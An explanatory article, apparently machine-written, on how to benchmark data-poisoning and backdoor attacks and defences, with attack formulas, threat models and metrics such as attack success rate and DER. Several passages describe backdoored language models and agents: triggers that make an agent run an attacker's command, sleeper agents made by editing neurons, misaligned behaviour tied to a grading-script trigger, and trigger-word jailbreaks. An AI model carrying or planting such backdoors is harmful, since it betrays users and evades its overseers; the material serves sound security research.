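# Benchmarking Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks: How to Compare Them and Which Defences Hold Up

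## What data poisoning and backdoor attacks are, and why they need a common test

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone changes or adds to the examples a machine-learning model learns from, called its training data, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker may want to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. Researchers have published dozens of such attacks and dozens of defences, but they have mostly chosen their own test conditions. If one attack is reported to succeed 90% of the time and another 70%, it may therefore be impossible to tell from those figures which is stronger.

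The first known poisoning attack, in 2006, targeted a program that generated signatures of computer worms, according to Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST. The problem has grown because datasets have become too large for anyone to look through. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) cite two datasets scraped from the web, one with about 9 million samples and the other with 233 million. Vassilev and colleagues point out that some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content.

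### How the victim's model gets made

The victim is the model that learns from the poisoned data, or the party who trains it. Tests differ mostly in how the model is trained.

A neural network has millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights a little each time to reduce the errors. Training from scratch starts with random weights, and the network learns everything from the training data. That takes a lot of data and computing, so many developers start from a model that somebody else has trained. Fine-tuning means continuing to train such a model on a smaller dataset for a particular job.

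Transfer learning means reusing what a model learned on one dataset for a different task. In image work, the developer reuses the feature extractor, the layers that turn a picture into a list of numbers describing it, and puts a new classifier on top. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes full tuning, which trains both parts on the new data, from partial tuning, which freezes the extractor and trains only the classifier. The difference matters a great deal to an attacker, because poisons can influence only the classifier when the extractor is frozen, but the attacker may also know exactly how the victim's model will represent every image.

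Language models are trained in several stages. Developers pre-train them on huge amounts of text, fine-tune them on example answers to instructions, and often train them further on human raters' preferences. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists each of these stages as a point where poisoning can occur.

### Three goals

Take a company that trains a classifier to name traffic signs from photographs, some of which strangers have uploaded.

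Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label a particular photograph of a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. In a triggerless attack, which Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning, the attacker uploads altered training pictures but leaves that photograph unchanged. If the attack works, the classifier mislabels that photograph and behaves normally on other pictures.

Another attacker wants a model to read any stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed-limit sign. This is a backdoor attack, and the attacker must poison the training data and later put the sticker on a sign. In the literature, triggerless attacks usually aim at a single image and backdoor attacks at whole classes of images. Schwarzschild and colleagues regard that difference as a convention, since an attacker could design a triggerless attack against a collection of images. The difference still affects any comparison,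 because fooling a model on one chosen image is a different achievement from fooling it on every image with a sticker.

A third attacker, perhaps a competitor, uses availability poisoning to lower the classifier's accuracy across the board. This is the easiest of the three attacks to notice, because the company's routine accuracy checks will usually reveal it. Those checks are of little use against the other two attackers, who want accuracy on ordinary signs to stay unchanged. Benchmarks for neural networks have concentrated on triggerless and backdoor attacks.

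Attackers also differ in whether they mislabel their poisons. The simplest way to plant the sticker backdoor is to upload pictures of stop signs with stickers, labelled "speed limit". BadNets, the 2017 attack that started research on backdoor poisoning, did essentially this with a small patch. Such poisons are called dirty-label, and a person checking the pictures would spot the wrong labels. Clean-label poisons keep their correct label and rely on subtle changes to the image. Attackers typically need more of them, but they suit someone who can submit pictures without controlling how the company labels them.

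### What the attacker controls

Even the weakest attacker, who controls only some of the data, can do serious damage. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pre-trained language models of up to 4 billion parameters on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. When the trigger appeared, the largest model ran the attacker's command on the user's machine about 92% of the time.

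A stronger attacker runs the training, for instance because the sign company has outsourced it, and can adjust the trigger and the model's weights together until they fit each other. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sorts 20 backdoor attacks by this distinction: 12 need access only to the data, seven assume control of the training, and one appears under both headings.

An attacker can also supply a finished model that already contains a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes turning a capable agent into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, though it also found that frontier agents can detect such edits. The attack is easier still if the attacker can change the network's architecture. One attack in Pang and colleagues' collection adds a module that recognises the trigger and overwrites the prediction, leaving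 the original network unchanged, but anyone who compares the model with its specification may notice the extra module.

Companies that build on other people's data and models face both kinds of threat. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) names poisoned public datasets and backdoored pre-trained models as the two common routes of attack. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on coding agents through both.

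Knowledge is a separate matter from control. In a white-box test the attacker knows the victim's model and can craft poisons against it. In a black-box test the attacker crafts them on some other model and hopes that they carry over. Grey-box covers the ground between, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. (Elsewhere in security research, "black-box" often implies that the attacker can send queries to the victim's system. In poisoning benchmarks it generally means that the attacker has never seen the victim.)

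Suppose one attack on the sign classifier succeeds 95% of the time by editing weights, and another succeeds 60% of the time by uploading 500 photographs. The higher success rate does not by itself make the weight-editing attack more dangerous, because that attack works only if the company installs a file from the attacker, while the other needs only an upload form. A fair comparison holds the attacker's access fixed, or at least reports the two groups separately.

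Attack labels also need checking, because the same label can cover attackers with different levels of access. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for language models, lists data poisoning as an attack that requires only training data and rates its practicality as high. But it also describes the attacker as having full control over the training process. An outsider who can only submit data fits the first description but not the second.

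### What the defender has, and when the defence acts

Defenders also differ in their access. The sign company may have the full training set, including the poisoned examples, or it may have downloaded a model and never seen the data. It may be able to inspect the model's weights, or it may only be able to send pictures to someone else's service. Many methods also require a small sample of data known to be clean. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists limited access to such a sample as a practical constraint on defenders.

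Wu and colleagues divide defences by the point at which they act:

- Before training, the company searches the dataset for poisons and throws them out.
- During training, it accepts that the data may be bad and changes the procedure so that the model does not pick up the backdoor. These methods often separate suspicious examples from the rest as they go.
- After training, it examines the finished model for a backdoor, or tries to remove one by pruning neurons or by fine-tuning. Of the 32 defences in BackdoorBench, 18 belong here.
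- At the time of use, it leaves the backdoor in place and tries to catch the sticker, either by rejecting the suspicious picture or by recovering the right answer for it.

The choice of defence depends on which data and models the defender has. Filtering training data does not help a company that downloaded a model already containing a backdoor. A company without clean examples cannot fine-tune on them, but one pruning method in BackdoorBench needs only the model's weights. That method may still be more useful than one that also needs clean data, even if it removes somewhat fewer backdoors. Triggerless attacks leave no trigger, such as a sticker, to look for when the model is used, so results against backdoors do not necessarily apply to them.

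### Four attacks, four different tests

Some tests differ because they assume attackers with different access, which makes the threats themselves different, but much of the variation between papers has no such justification. Schwarzschild and colleagues reviewed the original papers on four well-known attacks on image classifiers, two triggerless and two backdoor, all presented as clean-label. They recorded what was tried across all of each paper's experiments, then re-created one of its main tests as closely as they could. The table below combines the two. The perturbation bound ε is the most that any pixel value may change from the original image, on a scale from 0 to 255. CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset of small images in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training.

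| | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | one chosen image | one chosen image | any image with the trigger | any image with the trigger |
| Optimiser for the victim | Adam | Adam | SGD | SGD |
| Data augmentation | no | no | yes | no |
| Training of the victim | frozen extractor; full fine-tuning | frozen extractor; full fine-tuning | from scratch | frozen extractor |
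| Attacker's knowledge | white-box | grey-box, black-box | black-box | white-box |
| Smallest ε tried | no bound | 25.5 | 8 | 16 |
| Victim in the re-created test | AlexNet variant | ResNet-18 | narrow ResNet | AlexNet variant |
| Poisons in the re-created test | 50 in 50,000 | 5 in 500 | 500 in 50,000 | 800 in 50,000 |

Adam and SGD are two procedures for adjusting the weights, augmentation means randomly flipping or cropping the training pictures, and AlexNet and ResNet are families of image networks, AlexNet being the older. No two columns agree. (The black-box entry for convex polytope is doubtful, since the text of the same paper counts it among the attacks whose authors had skipped that case.)

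In the re-created tests, the four attacks succeeded in 92%, 88%, 86% and 69% of attempts, from left to right. These rates alone can't be used to rank the attacks, because a higher rate may reflect an easier test rather than a better attack. Feature collision, which had the highest rate, had no hard limit on how far it could distort a picture, and its attacker knew the victim's network. The clean-label backdoor had to work on a network that was trained from scratch and that its attacker had not seen.

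Direct comparisons in the original papers were not much more reliable. The convex polytope paper compared its attack with feature collision, but it set a fixed limit on how much its own poisons could change each pixel, while feature collision only penalized large changes. The papers also used different images. The feature collision paper mostly tried to get airplanes classified as frogs, while the convex polytope paper used ships and frogs. Even the term "transfer learning" was used loosely. All three attacks proposed for that setting were tested on models fine-tuned on images that overlapped with their pre-training data, which a company adapting a downloaded model to its own signs would not normally do.

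A common test has to specify the clean data as well as the poisoning rate, the share of the training data that is poisoned. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on transcripts of cheating, all of which carried a prompt saying that the only goal was to pass the grading script. The model then gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, roughly as often as before the training. When the researchers mixed in clean examples with an ordinary prompt, so that only 20% of the data was poisoned, the rate under the grading-script prompt rose to 16%. Their explanation is that the clean examples provide a contrast with the grading-script prompt, so the model ties the bad behaviour to that trigger rather than to the task in general. The models were small and the datasets purpose-built, but they show that the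 same poisons can be nearly harmless in one training set and plant a backdoor in another.

One drawback of a common test is that it will run some attacks in settings their inventors did not design them for. Schwarzschild and colleagues tried to keep their standard settings close to the original threats, and they left one newer attack out of their transfer-learning tests because its inventors had not proposed it for that use.

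### From TrojanZoo to the language-model benchmarks

Early common tests covered different parts of the problem. TrojAI was a contest in which defenders had to identify backdoored models in a pool of more than 10,000, without knowing which attacks had produced them. Pang and colleagues first posted TrojanZoo in December 2020 as an open alternative that let anyone run a known attack against a known defence. By early 2022 it held eight attacks and 14 defences, all for image classifiers. The benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues at the University of Maryland, first posted in June 2020 and published in conference proceedings in 2021, compares only attacks, but includes triggerless ones. It allows attackers to change only data, whereas TrojanZoo's attacker gives the victim a malicious feature extractor, so success rates from the two cannot be compared. BackdoorBench began with eight attacks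 and nine defences, and by 2024 had grown to 20 attacks and 32 defences, with 11,492 attack-defence pairings. That same year Li and colleagues extended the approach to language models that write free text, running more than 200 experiments with eight attacks and six models, and later added seven defences. *ELBA-Bench* (2025) focuses on attacks suited to how people now adapt large models, either by fine-tuning only a small number of parameters or without fine-tuning at all.

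## Choosing the attacks to compare and how each one works

The Maryland benchmark compares six attacks on image classifiers. Four are triggerless: feature collision, convex polytope, Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew. The other two, the clean-label backdoor and the hidden-trigger backdoor, use a small patch as the trigger. In all six, the attacker makes poisons by slightly altering ordinary pictures, called base images. These usually come from the class that the attacker wants the model to output. For example, an attacker who wants the model to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign alters pictures of speed-limit signs and leaves their labels unchanged.

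For a deep network, an attacker can't feasibly search directly for the small changes that make the trained model get the target wrong, because that would mean tracing the effect of each pixel through every step of training. An earlier attack, MetaPoison, approximated the calculation by looking only a few steps ahead. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) reports that this still took computation equivalent to 8,893 passes through the training data. The six attacks use shortcuts that need less computation. Each shortcut depends on how the victim trains, so we can use the formulas to predict where an attack should fail before testing it.

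In the formulas below, t is the target image, b is a base image and p is the poison made from it. f(x) is the feature extractor's output for image x, which can be read as a point in a "feature space". ‖u − v‖ is the distance between points u and v, and |p − b| ≤ ε is the limit on pixel changes.

### Attacks that rely on the feature extractor

Feature collision comes from Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. The attacker chooses p to minimise

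‖f(p) − f(t)‖² + β‖p − b‖²

The first term pulls the poison towards the target in feature space. The second keeps it looking like the base image, and β sets the balance between them. (Where the Maryland benchmark imposes a pixel limit, it replaces the second term with |p − b| ≤ ε.) A person sees a speed-limit sign and labels it as one, but the extractor's output is close to its output for the stop sign. The victim's classifier separates the classes with a straight boundary in feature space, and training must shift that boundary to put the poison on the speed-limit side. Because the target is so close to the poison, it tends to end up on that side too. When Shafahi and colleagues added one poison and retrained only the last layer of a network, the boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average.

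This works if the attacker knows the extractor, the extractor stays fixed and the classifier is flexible enough to fit one odd example. The last condition was easy to meet in that experiment, because the layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training images to fit. When the victim retrained every layer, the boundary hardly moved, and the early layers adjusted until the poison's features matched its own class again and moved away from the target's. To prevent this, the researchers used about 50 poisons and blended a faint copy of the target into each. Feature collision should therefore work best against a known, frozen extractor and a small training set. It should weaken under full fine-tuning and mostly fail when the victim trains from scratch or uses a different network.

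The hidden-trigger backdoor, from Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, applies the same idea to a patched picture. The attacker minimises

‖f(p) − f(t̃)‖², subject to |p − b| ≤ ε

where t̃ is a picture from the class under attack with the trigger patch pasted on. The patch itself never appears in the training data. One poison made this way would cover only one picture with the patch in one place, so Saha and colleagues make many poisons together. At each step they draw fresh pictures, paste the patch at random positions, pair each poison with a nearby patched picture and move it a little closer. Because the attack still depends on a known and nearly fixed extractor, it should fail where feature collision fails. (Anyone comparing the papers should watch the vocabulary: what Saha and colleagues call the "target" category is the base class in the Maryland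 benchmark.)

Convex polytope drops the requirement that a poison land on the target. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, surround the target with k poisons instead, minimising

‖f(t) − Σ cⱼ f(pⱼ)‖² / ‖f(t)‖², subject to cⱼ ≥ 0, Σ cⱼ = 1 and |pⱼ − bⱼ| ≤ ε

The coefficients cⱼ make the sum a weighted average of the poisons' features, and the attacker searches over both the poisons and the coefficients. All such averages form the convex hull of the poisons' features, which for three points is the triangle between them. A linear classifier that puts every poison in one class also puts everything in their hull in that class, because the region it assigns to a class has no dents or holes. Zhu and colleagues sum this objective over up to 18 of their own networks, with separate coefficients for each, to prepare for an unknown victim.

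Bullseye Polytope, by Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), fixes all the coefficients at 1/k:

‖f(t) − (1/k) Σ f(pⱼ)‖² / ‖f(t)‖², subject to |pⱼ − bⱼ| ≤ ε

The convex polytope objective reaches zero as soon as the target is inside the hull, so the search can stop with the target just inside the edge. Equal coefficients pull the target to the centre. To test whether centring helped beyond simply fixing the coefficients, Aghakhani and colleagues also tried nine sets of fixed but unequal coefficients. The attack generally did better the closer the coefficients were to equal, especially on unfamiliar architectures. Dropping the search for coefficients also cut the time to make five poisons from 1,002 minutes to 47, which matters when an attack has to be repeated a hundred times.

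### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the extractor produces only two numbers per image, so that every image is a point on a plane. In the attacker's network, the target and a colliding poison are both at (5, 5). The victim's network places the target half a unit further right and every poison half a unit further left, so the target is at (5.5, 5) and the poison is at (4.5, 5). The vertical line x = 5 now separates them, so the victim can fit the poison perfectly and still classify the target correctly.

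With three poisons at (2, 3), (8, 3) and (5, 9), none is close to the target, but their average is (5, 5). In the victim's network they move to (1.5, 3), (7.5, 3) and (4.5, 9). The target, now at (5.5, 5), is still inside the triangle they form, because weighting the poisons by 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3 gives exactly that point. Any straight boundary with all three poisons on one side therefore has the target on that side too.

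Centring matters if the triangle starts further left, with corners at (0.5, 3), (6.5, 3) and (3.5, 9). The target is still inside, so the convex polytope objective is zero and the search has nothing left to improve. The Bullseye objective is not zero, because the average is (3.5, 5). In the victim's network the right-hand edge crosses the target's height at 5, and the target, at 5.5, falls outside. (Zhu and colleagues write that setting every coefficient to 1/k gives feature collision. It actually gives Bullseye Polytope, since poisons can average out to the target without any of them being near it.)

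Surrounding the target with poisons is less reliable than a two-dimensional picture suggests. Five poisons span at most four dimensions, while the extractor in Shafahi and colleagues' experiment produces 2,048 numbers per image, so the target will almost never lie exactly inside the poisons' convex hull in a victim's network. Zhu and colleagues argue that being close to the hull may be enough. If an attack succeeds whenever the target is within some distance ρ of a suitable point, that point must be a poison for feature collision but can be anywhere in the hull for convex polytope, so convex polytope works for a larger range of target positions.

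So both surrounding attacks should beat feature collision on an unfamiliar network, but still do worse there than on a known one. Their advantage also depends on the attacker's networks resembling the victim's. Aghakhani and colleagues found that centring hardly helped when the attacker's and victim's networks shared no training images. The guarantee concerns a linear classifier on top of fixed features, so full fine-tuning should weaken both attacks, and training from scratch should weaken them more. To survive fine-tuning, both attacks surround the target in several layers at once. Convex polytope almost never succeeded against fine-tuning without this.

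### Attacks that rely on how the network learns

Witches' Brew doesn't need a fixed extractor. If the attacker could upload the stop-sign photograph labelled "speed limit", the victim's model would simply learn the wrong answer. Geiping and colleagues instead make poisons that push the weights in the same direction as that mislabelled photograph would. The attacker minimises

1 − cos(∇L(t, y), Σ ∇L(pᵢ, y)), subject to |pᵢ − bᵢ| ≤ ε

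Here y is the class the attacker wants, which is also the poisons' correct label. L is the model's error on an example, and ∇L is its gradient, which the training procedure uses to adjust each weight. The cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the gradients stay aligned, each step that reduces the error on the poisons also moves the model towards classifying the target as y.

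The attacker needs to know the victim's architecture, but not its starting weights, the order of its training examples or the random crops and flips it applies. Geiping and colleagues apply random crops and flips while making the poisons so that the effect survives them. The attack relies on poisons aligned for one trained network staying aligned as the weights of the victim's network change during training. Of the six attacks, this one should work best when the victim trains from scratch. It is likely to be weakest when the victim uses a different architecture, because the attacker computes the gradients for the weights of a particular network.

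Gradient matching can also plant a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) combine it with a hidden trigger, select which images to poison, and retrain the attacker's model while making the poisons. They designed the attack because the original hidden-trigger attack did not work on networks trained from scratch.

The clean-label backdoor exploits something else about learning. Suppose the attacker pastes a patch on correctly labelled pictures of birds. A network can recognise the birds without the patch and has little reason to learn it. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, tried this and found it ineffective. They therefore make the bird harder to recognise first, choosing a small change δ that maximises

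L(b + δ, y), subject to |δ| ≤ ε

and then paste the patch on b + δ. The label is still correct, but the patch is now the easier clue. The attacker computes δ on a separate network, so this attack depends less than the collision attacks on knowing the victim's weights. (A second version gets the same effect by using an image generator to blend the bird partway towards another class.)

This attack needs a victim that can learn the patch. A frozen feature extractor may barely respond to it, leaving the classifier on top with nothing to use, so the attack should do poorly in that kind of transfer learning. It also needs enough poisons to make the patch a reliable clue to the label. Random crops can remove a patch from the corner and flips can move it, so Tsipras and colleagues put a copy in each of the four corners. A single-patch version should do worse when the victim augments its data.

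### The triggers used to test defences

Studies of defences mostly use other backdoor attacks, which differ in ways that matter to a defender. A trigger can be visible or invisible to a person checking the data, and it can be fixed (the same on every image) or input-specific. *DeBackdoor* (2025) notes that input-specific triggers get past detectors that look for one pattern shared by all inputs. Wrong labels make poisoned images easier to find. Tsipras and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank a training set of 50,000 by how badly each label fitted. The 300 worst included about 20 of the 100 mislabelled (dirty-label) poisons.

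The first four rows below follow Wu and colleagues' classification in BackdoorBench, which does not include Narcissus.

| Attack | Visibility | Same on every image? | Labels | Attacker's access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | visible | yes | dirty | data |
| Blended | invisible | yes | dirty | data |
| WaNet | invisible | no | dirty | data and training |
| SIG | invisible | yes | clean | data |
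| Narcissus | faint | yes | clean | data |

The BadNets attack (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) adds a patch q to an image x, producing (1 − m)x + mq, where m is 1 under the patch and 0 elsewhere. The paper assumed that the attacker ran and fully controlled the victim's training, but the attack works with poisoned data alone, and benchmarks now use it that way.

Blended spreads the trigger over the whole picture. The poisoned image is (1 − α)x + αq, where x is the original picture, q is a second picture and α is a small opacity, so the trigger looks like a faint overlay. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) introduced the attack in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. They assume the attacker knows neither the victim's model nor its training data, and they needed only about 50 poisoned images in a set of about 600,000 face images.

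WaNet bends the picture slightly and smoothly instead of overlaying a pattern. The attacker can use the same warp every time, but the pixels that change depend on the picture, so Wu and colleagues class the trigger as input-specific. *WaNet* (2021) reports that in early trials, networks learned small pixel artefacts instead of the warp. The fix changes the training procedure, so an attacker who can only upload data cannot carry out the full attack.

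SIG adds faint vertical stripes. In a picture w pixels wide, every pixel in column j changes by Δ sin(2πnj/w), where n is the number of waves across the picture and Δ is their strength. The attacker adds the stripes only to pictures that already belong to the target class and changes no labels. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019) used six waves with a strength of 20 out of 255 on traffic signs, and found that stronger stripes at test time made the attack more effective. SIG does not make its base images harder to recognise. By Tsipras and colleagues' reasoning, a network can classify those images without learning the stripes, so SIG should need to poison a large share of the target class.

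Narcissus also leaves labels unchanged, but it gets the model to learn the trigger in the opposite way from the clean-label backdoor. The attacker searches for one faint pattern that raises a model's confidence in the target class when added to pictures of that class. If the target class is "bird", the pattern becomes a stronger sign of "bird" than the natural features in most bird pictures, so the victim's network readily learns it. According to *Narcissus* (2022), the attacker needs only some examples of the target class and can succeed by altering 0.05% of the training data or less.

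All of these are static triggers except arguably WaNet's. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, define a static trigger as one with the same appearance and position in training and at test time. They show that attacks using static triggers are vulnerable when the test trigger differs from the training trigger. The hidden-trigger backdoor avoids part of this problem by training with the patch in random positions.

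### Choosing a set

The attacks in a comparison should work by different mechanisms. Suppose a defence only finds and removes small patches. It would stop ten out of eleven attacks in a test made up of ten patch attacks and WaNet, but only one out of three in a test of BadNets, SIG and WaNet. The ten patch attacks are close to one test repeated ten times, so the average mostly reflects how many patch attacks the tester included. This is a realistic problem, since six of the 20 attacks in BackdoorBench each use a visible local pattern that is the same on every image. Abbasi and colleagues find that many older defences do well against reusable patches but struggle with triggers that vary by input.

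An attack's name doesn't always show how it works. The hidden-trigger backdoor works more like feature collision than like the clean-label backdoor, and Sleeper Agent is closer to Witches' Brew than to the attack whose trigger it borrows. A tester who wants four different mechanisms from the Maryland benchmark could choose feature collision, Bullseye Polytope, Witches' Brew and the clean-label backdoor, though only the first three share a goal.

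Attacks being compared need to have closely matching goals. All six Maryland attacks aim at a particular wrong class, but the triggerless attacks and the backdoors are still best ranked separately because their targets differ in scope. Backdoors also differ from one another, and *BELT* (2023) distinguishes those that work on pictures of any class from those that work only on one source class. BadNets can be either, depending on which pictures the attacker poisons, so a tester has to choose one version before comparing it with other attacks.

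A set also needs both old and recent attacks. Wu and colleagues include classic attacks as a baseline and recent ones from leading venues to show how far the field has moved. They leave out methods that are hard to reproduce, for example because they have too many settings. That is sensible, but a defence can then do well in the benchmark without being tested against the more complicated attacks. Some recent attacks also need a different kind of victim. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) describes an attack against developers who add AI-generated pictures to their training data, and it would make little sense to run it against a victim who doesn't.

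BadNets, Blended, SIG and Narcissus are a reasonable starting set for testing defences against an attacker who can only upload data. All four can make a model classify images of any class as one chosen class, and the set includes both attacks that change labels and attacks that leave them correct. None of them uses an input-specific trigger. SSBA, an attack in BackdoorBench, would be a good addition because it computes a different faint pattern for each image and needs access only to the data. WaNet's trigger is also input-specific, but the attacker must control training, so WaNet can go in a separate comparison with other attacks of that kind.

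## Measuring whether an attack or a defence succeeds

A test needs at least two scores, one for how well the attack works and one for how well the model does its ordinary work. Papers often use the same names for these scores but calculate them differently.

### Attack success rate

For a triggerless attack, one trial consists of choosing a target image, making the poisons, training the victim and checking whether the victim gives the target the attacker's label. Each trial either succeeds or fails, so the attack success rate is

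ASR = successful trials / all trials

For a backdoor, testers usually train one model, add the trigger to many test images and calculate

ASR = triggered images classified as the attacker's class / all triggered images

An attack success rate (ASR) of 90% can mean that 90 out of 100 poisoned models each got one image wrong, or that a single poisoned model got 90% of its images wrong. The Maryland benchmark measures ASR the first way, even for backdoors, with one patched target image per trial. BackdoorBench measures it the second way.

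The second formula can also give the same model a different ASR depending on which images the tester counts. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) leaves out images that already belong to the attacker's class. If a tester includes them, a trigger that does nothing still scores about 9% with ten equal classes and a model that is 93% accurate, because the model correctly puts most of those images in that class. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) is stricter and counts only inputs that the backdoored model classifies correctly before the trigger is added. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) counts only images from the one class under attack, such as dogs that the attacker wants the model to call cats.

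### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs, without a trigger, that the model classifies correctly. A defence that lowers it makes the model worse for all its users. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. Of those at AI conferences, about 65% reported attack success rate (ASR), but only 48% reported clean accuracy. At security conferences, the figures were about 80% and 39%. A low ASR means little without clean accuracy, because a model that can no longer classify anything correctly will usually not respond to the trigger either.

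Robust accuracy is the share of triggered inputs to which the model gives their true label. ASR and robust accuracy add up to at most 100%, and any remainder is the share of triggered inputs that the model puts in other wrong classes. Suppose a defence cuts the ASR of the yellow-sticker backdoor to 5%. If robust accuracy is 88%, the classifier labels most stickered stop signs correctly. If it is 30%, the classifier assigns most of them to wrong classes that the attacker didn't choose, which can still endanger a driver.

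Wu and colleagues found that this remainder grew with the number of classes, from CIFAR-10 (10 classes) through GTSRB (43 traffic signs) and CIFAR-100 to Tiny ImageNet (200). They suggest that the true label is harder to recover when there are more candidates. Lower clean accuracy may be part of the reason. Their unpoisoned ResNet scored 94% on CIFAR-10 but only 58% on Tiny ImageNet, and a defence can't be expected to recover labels the model would have got wrong anyway. But clean accuracy doesn't explain the larger remainder on GTSRB, where it was 98%, so the number of classes probably matters as well.

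### Combining the scores for a defence

Many papers combine the change in ASR and the change in clean accuracy into one score. BackdoorBench uses the defence effectiveness rate:

DER = [max(0, ASR before − ASR after) − max(0, clean accuracy before − clean accuracy after) + 1] / 2

"Before" and "after" refer to the poisoned model without and with the defence. Here is the calculation for an attack with an ASR of 97% and a clean accuracy of 93%:

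| | ASR | Clean accuracy | Calculation | DER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defence that works | 5% | 91% | (0.92 − 0.02 + 1) / 2 | 0.95 |
| Defence that ruins the model | 0% | 10% | (0.97 − 0.83 + 1) / 2 | 0.57 |
| No defence | 97% | 93% | (0 − 0 + 1) / 2 | 0.50 |

With ten classes, 10% accuracy is no better than guessing. The ruined model is useless, but it still beats the untouched one, which at least works on ordinary pictures. Real defences do sometimes behave like this. When Abad and colleagues ran a defence called AIBD on CIFAR-100 with 0.5% of the data poisoned, it brought the average ASR to zero and left clean accuracy at 3.5%. (They used each defence's default settings, so AIBD might do better with tuning.)

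A defence that does nothing has a DER of 0.50, not zero, which makes the scale easy to misread. A DER of 0.57 is only 14% of the way from no defence to a perfect score. Papers don't always show this baseline. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), for example, prints a dash for the DER of an undefended model. The formula also treats a rise in ASR as no change, so a defence that makes the backdoor stronger can still score 0.50.

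DER is also limited by the strength of the undefended attack. A perfect defence removes the whole ASR without lowering accuracy, so the highest possible score is (1 + ASR before defence) / 2. If the undefended attack works only 20% of the time, that maximum is 0.60, yet a mediocre defence that cuts a strong attack from 97% to 60% can score 0.69. An average DER over many attacks therefore depends on how strong the attacks were. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports an average of 0.93 over seven attacks and four datasets, against 0.83 for the next best method. Under the standard formula, 0.93 is possible only if the undefended attacks succeeded at least 86% of the time on average, so it isn't comparable with an average from a test that used weaker attacks.

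Wu and colleagues added the robust improvement rate, which replaces the fall in ASR with the rise in robust accuracy:

RIR = [max(0, robust accuracy after − robust accuracy before) − max(0, clean accuracy before − clean accuracy after) + 1] / 2

If the defence in the first row of the table raises robust accuracy from 3% to 88%, its RIR is (0.85 − 0.02 + 1) / 2 = 0.92. If it raises robust accuracy from 3% to only 30%, its RIR is 0.63, but its DER is 0.95 in both cases.

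Both scores weight a point of clean accuracy the same as a point of ASR or robust accuracy. Few companies would weight them equally, since lost accuracy affects every input and a backdoor affects only triggered ones. An alternative is to fix the acceptable loss of clean accuracy and compare what each defence achieves within it. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) does roughly this, stopping its defences once clean accuracy has fallen by about 5%. Otherwise, it is safer to report ASR and clean accuracy side by side and use DER only for a first look.

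### What an unpoisoned model would have done

Attack success rate (ASR) includes mistakes the model would have made without poisoning. Dey and Islam trained a classifier on correct labels and tested it on images containing the trigger. It classified 6.1% of the dogs as cats but 0.1% of the trucks as deer. A defence that lowers ASR to 6% has therefore removed all of a dog-to-cat backdoor but only part of a truck-to-deer one.

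This starting rate can be much higher for language models. In a two-way sentiment task in BackdoorLLM, unpoisoned models gave the attacker's answer 51% to 57% of the time, so even a perfect attack could add less than 50 points. The benchmark's jailbreak test, in which the attacker wants the model to comply with harmful requests, has the same problem. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), which builds on BackdoorLLM, counts any non-refusal as a success in this setting, and a model with weak safety training will often fail to refuse even without an attack.

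Li and colleagues measured the jailbreak rate before and after a version of BadNets that uses a trigger word:

| | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-13B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unpoisoned, no trigger | 84.5% | 10.5% |
| Unpoisoned, with trigger | 83.2% | 15.8% |
| Poisoned, no trigger | 57.9% | 9.1% |
| Poisoned, with trigger | 89.8% | 90.9% |

Poisoning raised how often Llama complied with harmful requests containing the trigger by 75 percentage points. It raised Mistral's rate by only 7 points, because Mistral already complied with most harmful requests before poisoning. The attack looks equally successful on both models if you compare only the rates in the last row.

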